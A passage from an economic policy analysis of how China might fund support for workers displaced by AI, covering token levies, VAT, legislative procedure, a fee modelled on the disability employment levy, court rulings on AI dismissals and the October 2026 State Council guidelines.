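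A higher VAT rate would take some of the money back from the people it is meant to help. If shops passed on the full rise from 13% to 17%, a benefit of 2,000 yuan spent on goods taxed at the standard rate would buy what 1,932 yuan bought before. The claimant would still be far better off than without the benefit. But a low-paid worker who claims nothing would be poorer and would probably buy less, which weakens the case for VAT as a way to fund higher consumption. Lower rates on food and other necessities reduce the harm.

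Whatever form the tax takes, the government would have to decide whether to reserve the revenue for displaced workers. A separate fund would make the tax's purpose clear, might make firms more willing to pay, and would make it harder for officials to spend the money on roads or chip factories. But the fund would protect workers less than it seemed to if the government cut its other spending on the unemployed by the same amount. In 2025 the government put only 0.8 billion yuan from the general budget into the unemployment funds, so it has little to cut there, but it could cut what it spends on training and the minimum living allowance.

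The bigger problem with a separate fund is that its income may not rise when more people need help. The government can direct general budget revenue to wherever the need is greatest, but displaced workers would then have to compete with every other use of the money.

### What a million people would cost

Supporting one million people at 2,000 yuan a month for a year costs:

1,000,000 × 2,000 yuan × 12 = 24 billion yuan

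Actual spending per person is higher. The number of people on unemployment benefit rose from about 4.6 million to 5.57 million during 2025, averaging about 5.1 million. The 161.6 billion yuan of living benefits therefore came to about 31,700 yuan each, or roughly 2,640 yuan a month, including health contributions. At that rate, a year of benefits for a million people would cost 31.7 billion yuan. Giving each of them the maximum certificate subsidy would raise the total to 33.7 billion. If each instead took a year-long course at an illustrative price of 15,000 yuan, the total would be 46.7 billion.

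Ending the employer rebates, as Tang suggests, would free enough money to pay benefits to the first million displaced workers without any new tax. For larger numbers, the table compares the cost, at 33,700 yuan a person, with the two estimates of token-levy revenue based on June 2026 use. The comparison holds revenue constant as displacement rises.

| People supported for a year | Cost (billion yuan) | Left over if the levy raises 64 billion | Left over if it raises 183 billion |
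|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33.7 | 30.3 | 149.3 |
| 2 million | 67.4 | −3.4 | 115.6 |
| 5 million | 168.5 | −104.5 | 14.5 |
| 7 million | 235.9 | −171.9 | −52.9 |

The last row assumes that the 70 million jobs Citi considers at risk disappear evenly over ten years and that each worker needs support for one year. Neither is a forecast. Many dismissed workers have so far found new jobs quickly, and if the average claim lasted six months, the benefit would cost half as much. Insured workers can also claim from the existing fund, so the new tax would not have to pay for all of them.

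Revenue from the levy could well stay flat while AI displaced more workers, if developers needed fewer tokens for the same work or more companies ran models on their own servers. Even if the state collected the levy on every token, the AI that replaces one claims clerk would yield 500 yuan a year, while supporting the clerk would cost 33,700 yuan a year. Nearly all the money for that support would therefore have to come from uses of AI that displace nobody.

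Saving the early revenue would help only for a while. If the levy raised 64 billion yuan a year and the government saved it all for three years, it would have 192 billion. If five million people then needed support, the savings would cover the shortfall for about 22 months, not much longer than the clerk in Sichuan can draw unemployment benefit. After that, the government would have to draw on the general budget or cut benefits.

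If the levy is small, the money would do more good filling gaps in unemployment insurance. If one graduate in ten from the class of 2026 received 2,000 yuan a month for six months while looking for a first job, the cost would be about 15 billion yuan. The lowest estimate of the levy's revenue is three times that amount. The graduates would not have to prove that they were out of work because of AI.

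## How the proposal could become law, and what the government has done

The state would need legal authority to collect a levy on AI before it could use the money to support graduates. The national legislature would have to approve a new tax. The State Council could probably create a fee by itself, and ministries can withdraw some existing tax breaks with a joint announcement. The government has not publicly started work on a tax or a fee. It has told officials to consider jobs when they promote AI, and courts have made it harder for employers to dismiss people because of AI.

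### A new tax needs a law

Under Article 11 of China's Legislation Law, as amended in 2023, only the National People's Congress, the national legislature, and its Standing Committee, which meets between the yearly full sessions, may create a tax, set its rate or make the basic rules for collecting it. The finance ministry therefore could not introduce an AI substitution tax by decree, and neither could a city as a trial.

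The finance ministry's tax policy department would normally write the first draft with the State Taxation Administration, which would collect the tax. A charge for replacing workers would also involve the human resources ministry, which oversees employment and social insurance, and probably the planning and industry ministries, which promote AI. The State Council would then send a bill to the Standing Committee, which usually discusses a bill at three sessions before voting.

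A tax law can take years to pass and take effect, even when it changes little. Firms had been paying VAT for decades when the State Council submitted the VAT law in December 2022, but the Standing Committee took two years to pass it, and it took effect in January 2026. If an AI tax bill reached the Standing Committee in December 2027 and moved at the same speed, firms would start paying in January 2031.

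The legislature can shorten the process by authorising the State Council to make temporary rules, normally for no more than five years. This would suit Jiang's suggestion that China "explore" a tax, but authorisation would not guarantee that one is introduced. In October 2021 the Standing Committee authorised trials of a property tax in selected areas, but the following March the finance ministry said that conditions were not right for extending the trials to more cities that year.

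Officials would also learn less from a local trial of an AI tax than from one of a property tax. The owner of a flat in Shanghai cannot move it to Suzhou to avoid a property tax, but an insurer could fairly easily move its claims department there to avoid an AI tax. Officials might then conclude that an AI tax raises no money and destroys local jobs, even though the insurer could not have avoided a national tax by moving within China.

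### Changing the taxes China already has

Jiang's other recommendation, a better balance between taxes on capital and labour, needs much less legislation. In July 2026 the finance ministry, the tax administration and the industry ministry jointly announced that they would end several reliefs from the yearly vehicle tax, including the exemption for plug-in hybrid cars. The reliefs dated from 2012 and will end on 1 January 2027, according to the officials' explanation published by National Business Daily (2026). The ministries could act within six months because the vehicle tax law already allowed the government to grant such reliefs.

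Withdrawing a tax break for equipment could be simpler still. The immediate deduction for equipment and the extra VAT credit for manufacturers both expire at the end of 2027, so the government could end them by not renewing them.

The government can also make labour cheaper without a new law. In 2019 the State Council allowed provinces to reduce employers' pension contributions from 20% of wages to 16%. On a salary of 100,000 yuan, that saved an employer up to 4,000 yuan a year. Such cuts are expensive because the pension system collects less for every covered worker, whether or not AI threatens the job.

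### A fee could come first

In June Jiang recommended exploring new taxes or a compensation fee, according to Caixin. A fee might not need a vote in the legislature, because it could fall under government funds, a category of compulsory charges that the state collects for a particular public purpose. Under finance ministry rules from 2010, such a charge must be based on a law, a State Council regulation, or a document issued by the Communist Party leadership or the State Council.

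Pollution charges followed this route. The State Council issued rules for a national pollution fee in 1982, and firms paid it until an environmental protection tax replaced it in 2018. The Standing Committee received the tax bill in August 2016 and passed it that December. It moved quickly partly because officials already had years of experience measuring emissions and collecting the fee.

An AI fee would begin without that experience. There is no agreed way to measure how many clerks an AI system has replaced, whereas a factory's emissions can be measured at the chimney. Firms could also object that a compulsory charge on all AI users is really a tax, which the State Council should not impose without a law. That objection would be weaker if the fee were small, had a narrow purpose and paid for something the affected workers received.

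A new fee would also go against recent policy. For years the government has presented cuts in taxes and fees as help for business, and it turned the pollution fee into a tax partly to give the charge a firmer legal basis.

### Ten missing employees

China already charges firms according to whom they employ. Each province sets a quota for disabled staff of at least 1.5% of the workforce, and employers that fall short pay an employment security levy. The formula is:

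levy = (staff × quota − disabled employees) × average wage

For a firm with 1,000 staff, a 1.5% quota, five disabled employees and an average wage of 100,000 yuan, this gives:

(1,000 × 1.5% − 5) × 100,000 = 10 × 100,000 = 1 million yuan

Until the end of 2027, firms pay 90% of that amount if less than 1% of their staff are disabled, and half if they reach 1% but miss the quota. Firms with 30 or fewer staff pay nothing.

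| Disabled employees | Levy before reductions (yuan) | Levy after reductions (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 6 | 900,000 | 810,000 |
| 9 | 600,000 | 540,000 |
| 10 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

A sixth disabled employee saves the firm 90,000 yuan. If employing that person costs 125,000 yuan, including contributions, the firm gains as long as the work is worth more than 35,000 yuan. A tenth saves 290,000 yuan because the firm then qualifies for the larger reduction, so the firm would gain even if that employee did no work.

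Some firms do roughly that by putting a disabled person on the payroll, paying a small sum to use the person's disability certificate and providing no real job. If this cost a hypothetical 30,000 yuan a year, including contributions, the firm in the example would save 60,000 yuan on its sixth "employee". Chinese prosecutors have pursued such cases. Many other employers pay the levy.

Evidence from Austria, which has a similar charge, suggests that the incentive creates some real jobs. Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2013), in *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand for Disabled Workers?*, compared firms just above and below the size at which they had to employ another disabled person, and found that the charge led firms to employ more disabled workers. An AI fee may work less well, because it is aimed at firms that are often cutting staff and so have little room to respond by hiring.

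Officials can administer the Chinese levy because they can count the people on a payroll and check disability certificates, but there is no certificate showing that AI took someone's job. Under the formula, a firm also owes less if it cuts staff. If the firm in the example replaced 100 staff with AI and kept its five disabled employees, its quota would fall from 15 to 13.5 and its levy, before reductions, from 1 million yuan to 850,000.

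A fee modelled on this levy would therefore work better if it counted people whom officials can identify, such as employees in their first insured job. If a firm with 1,000 staff had to fill 2% of its posts with such employees and had only eight, it would be 12 short and, at the same average wage, would owe 1.2 million yuan. The fee would address the hiring freeze without anyone having to prove that AI caused it. But it would also charge firms that had stopped hiring because they had no orders, and some firms might replace their graduates with new ones after a year.

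### When an employer may dismiss someone for AI

Courts have already made it more expensive to replace some workers with AI. In April 2026 Caixin Global reported rulings that companies cannot dismiss workers simply to replace them with AI. One case, in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, involved a worker who checked the output of language models. When AI took over much of the work, the employer offered the worker another job at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000, and dismissed the worker for refusing it. The court found the dismissal unlawful.

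Courts decide such cases under Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law. It lets an employer end a contract, with notice and severance pay, if circumstances have changed so much since it was signed that it can no longer be performed and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Employers argue that AI is such a change. The courts have ruled that adopting AI is the company's own business decision, so the company should not be able to pass the risk on to the worker.

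The Sichuan clerk, with six years' service and a salary of 100,000 yuan, would receive about 50,000 yuan in compensation for a lawful dismissal and 100,000 for an unlawful one. The extra 50,000 works like a charge on the employer for replacing the clerk, but it goes to the clerk. If the AI service saves the employer 25,000 yuan a year, the extra compensation equals two years of savings. If the AI costs only about 7,000 yuan in tokens, the employer recovers the extra compensation in about five months.

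Dismissed workers have to bring a case to benefit, and a ruling in Hangzhou does not bind a court in Chengdu, though publicised cases influence other judges. The rulings do not help graduates who have not been hired. They may make the hiring freeze worse, since employers who expect difficulty dismissing workers have more reason not to recruit.

Employers can also use Article 41, which covers layoffs of at least 20 people or 10% of the workforce. It allows them after "major technological innovation" if the firm has first tried to change the workers' contracts and still has too many staff. The firm must explain the situation to the union or all staff 30 days ahead and report its plan to the local labour office. Those reports would supply some of the missing records needed to charge an AI fee, but basing the fee on them would tempt firms to keep each round of layoffs below that threshold.

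### The guidelines of 23 October

The government's fullest response to AI and employment is a set of 18 measures from the State Council's General Office, dated 16 October 2026 and published a week later. Their stated aim is "employment-friendly" development. Farquharson found the call for caution in labour-intensive industries unusually direct, but most of the measures promote AI, for example by making it cheaper for small firms to adopt.

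| Measure | Who is to act | Force | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess job risks when reviewing market-access projects that could cost many jobs | Officials | Instruction | No payer named |
| Assess job risks of other AI projects | Officials | As local conditions suggest | No payer named |
| Control the scope, strength and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | Local governments and ministries | Instruction, but with no measurable limit | No charge on firms |
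| Give staff advance notice, help them change jobs and try an "unemployment buffer period" | Employers | Encouragement | No payer named |
| Offer displaced workers advice, training and job placement | Public employment services | Under existing rules | No new funding named |

The guidelines are addressed to provincial governments and central ministries, which are expected to carry them out. They are not a law, and they set no penalty for private firms that give their staff no warning. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that the plan directs officials to assess risks but only urges companies to give notice.

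The risk assessments are the strongest new measure, but they would miss much office work. A company needs permission to run robotaxis, which gives officials a chance to ask what will happen to taxi drivers, but an insurer normally needs no permit to subscribe to an AI service. The General Office sets no limit on job losses above which officials must refuse a project. It tells the departments concerned to arrange support for people who have to change jobs, so officials may well approve a project after an assessment and offer training to the workers affected.

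The buffer period has no fixed length, and the General Office does not say whether workers would stay on full pay. If an employer kept each clerk for three months after AI had taken over the work, wages and contributions would come to 31,250 yuan a clerk, or 1.25 million yuan for 40 clerks. A charge of 25,000 yuan for each replaced job would come to 1 million yuan. A compulsory buffer could therefore cost firms as much as a substantial tax, and the clerks would receive the money directly. But a voluntary buffer will appeal mainly to employers that already treat their staff well.

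The guidelines include no tax, levy or fee on AI. The closest passage calls for making good use of the "dividends" of AI to protect employment and improve living standards, but doesn't explain how the state would obtain them. The human resources and planning departments are to coordinate the work, and the guidelines name no role for the finance ministry.

Some of the measures should at least produce better evidence. The General Office wants a special survey of how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how the demand for skills changes. It also wants departments to share data on industries and employment. A future tax on replacing workers with AI would need much of this information. In addition, the office wants plans for handling large-scale unemployment to cover the risk from AI.

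The human resources ministry said on 27 January that it was already drafting a document on AI's effect on jobs, as Li (2026) reported in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*. The State Council had also called for assessments of AI's risks to employment in its "Artificial Intelligence+" opinions of August 2025. The fact that the guidelines came four months after Jiang's speech therefore does not show that they were a response to her. Jiang may have advised officials privately, but there is no published record of it.

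### What tax officials have said

As of early December 2026, neither the finance ministry nor the State Taxation Administration is known to have replied publicly to Jiang. This does not mean they have rejected the proposal, since Chinese ministries rarely respond in public to suggestions made in conference speeches and often work on tax changes long before announcing them. In 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for research into a tax system suited to new kinds of business, so officials have a general mandate to study the subject.

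In practice, the tax authorities appear to support automation. *共育机器人产业创新生态* (Economic Information Daily, August 2026) describes tax offices in Beijing helping robot makers claim the extra deduction for research, the 15% profit tax rate and VAT refunds on software. An official in Shijingshan district wanted firms to receive every relief they were entitled to. Nationally, the main policies supporting innovation and manufacturing provided 1.91 trillion yuan in tax and fee cuts and refunds in the first half of 2026.

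That figure is more than ten times the highest estimate of a token levy's annual revenue. If the second half of the year matched the first, withdrawing a twentieth of the support would raise about 191 billion yuan, slightly more than that estimate. This comparison somewhat overstates the potential revenue, because VAT refunds are partly a matter of returning money sooner, and much of the support has nothing to do with AI. Still, the existing tax rules in Jiang's October argument could involve more money than a new tax.

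Officials and tax experts have paid more attention to ordinary questions about AI income. In *AI短剧、数字人直播等新业态如何纳税*, Xinhua (2026) asked accounting professors who should pay tax on the earnings of a "digital human", an animated presenter that sells goods on live video. Ma Delin of Nanjing Audit University replied that a digital human has no legal status and generally cannot be a taxpayer, so whoever controls it and receives the income pays. An AI tax would likewise have to be charged to a company or a person, even if the software resembled an employee.

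The professors also described a form of tax avoidance that a new tax would face. Some online creators set up several shell businesses so that pay for their own work looks like business income, and some agencies spread a digital presenter's earnings over many accounts. Internet platforms must now report the identity and income of the people who work through them. Those reports could help the state see what couriers earn, but they could not help it see why an insurer stopped hiring.

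State media have taken the idea of an AI tax seriously. In July, Economic Daily's *向“AI员工”征税？* (2026) discussed charging income tax on "AI employees" at the level of the people they replace. It presented an AI tax as a way to realign a tax base that shrinks when people lose their pay. The commentary does not mention Jiang and is not a commitment by any ministry.

Public discussion after the guidelines mostly concerned remedies other than a tax. Yicai's *国办发文定调！缓解AI就业替代，解法有哪些* (2026) collected calls for social security reform, AI legislation and investment in services, where demand could grow, but none for a tax. The view closest to Jiang's came from Wei Qijia of the State Information Center, who, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), suggested regulating unnecessary displacement that brings no social benefit. Jiang had said much the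 same at Boao in 2025. Wei did not say who would decide which displacement was unnecessary, and a firm would presumably count lower costs and cheaper goods as benefits.

### The case for waiting

The greatest political obstacle is that the government wants firms to adopt AI soon. Under the "Artificial Intelligence+" policy, the State Council aims for more than 70% uptake of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A charge that slowed adoption would work against those targets. This objection applies much more strongly to a tax on all AI use than to a charge on replaced jobs.

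Local governments have their own reasons to resist. They keep half of VAT and 40% of company profit tax, and they compete for investment with land, subsidies and cheap computing power. The guidelines encourage a regional division of AI business, with core industries in the east and work such as data labelling and device manufacturing in central and western regions. If provinces could choose the rate of an AI fee, many would choose a low one. Under the environmental protection tax, provinces can charge between 1.2 and 12 yuan per unit of air pollution. Beijing chose the maximum, while Jilin, Gansu and others chose the minimum. A uniform national rate would prevent provinces from undercutting one another.

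Rivalry with the United States makes any extra cost for Chinese AI companies look risky. China Business Journal called AI a strategic high ground in competition between great powers when it introduced its November interview with Li Xuhong, who favors adapting existing taxes first. But the risk depends on who pays. A levy on tokens would fall on developers or their customers, while a charge on an insurer that replaces clerks would affect developers only through lower sales. If China charged for use within the country, the charge would apply to American models too. American legislators are also considering taxes on AI, but their bills have not passed, so China might still be acting alone.

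Many Chinese economists fear that an AI tax would discourage industrial upgrading. Farquharson explains that this is partly because weak demand and poor returns on investment have squeezed profits, and firms hope AI will cut their costs. The tax would hit them when they have little money to spare. It could bankrupt a struggling factory that needed automation to survive, and destroy more jobs than it saved.

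Supporters have tried to design a tax that avoids this problem. In *AI加速发展期需构建社会新平衡体系* (2026), Li Wenlong, who heads a digital economy institute in Zhejiang, proposes keeping tax breaks for frontier research and moderately taxing commercial AI that replaces workers on a large scale and earns monopoly profits. The revenue would go into a fund for retraining and people out of work. Li fears that otherwise the gains from AI will stay private while the public bears the costs. The plan would spare the struggling factory, but also the insurer in a competitive market, however many clerks it replaced, because the insurer would earn no monopoly profit.

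Song Xuetao's team at Sinolink Securities offers another reply in *向AI征税？* (2026). The team accepts that AI's effects are still at an early stage and that economists often exaggerate the short-term impact of technology. But it argues that economists also tend to underestimate the long-term impact, and that institutions for distributing income change slowly. One economist in Farquharson's survey warned that social security reform could take ten to twenty years. The VAT law took three years, so the argument for drafting an AI tax early is persuasive, but it doesn't justify collecting the tax early. The legislature could pass a law that starts at a rate of zero and sets out when the rate may rise.

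The decision on vehicle tax gives supporters a more practical example. China exempted many new-energy vehicles from the tax while the industry was young. By 2025 these vehicles made up more than half of new car sales, and the officials who ended the relief said that restoring the tax would be fairer and help it redistribute income. The government was willing to withdraw support from an industry it still favours once that industry could manage without it. Ministries will have to decide by the end of 2027 whether the same is true of the industries that receive tax breaks for equipment.
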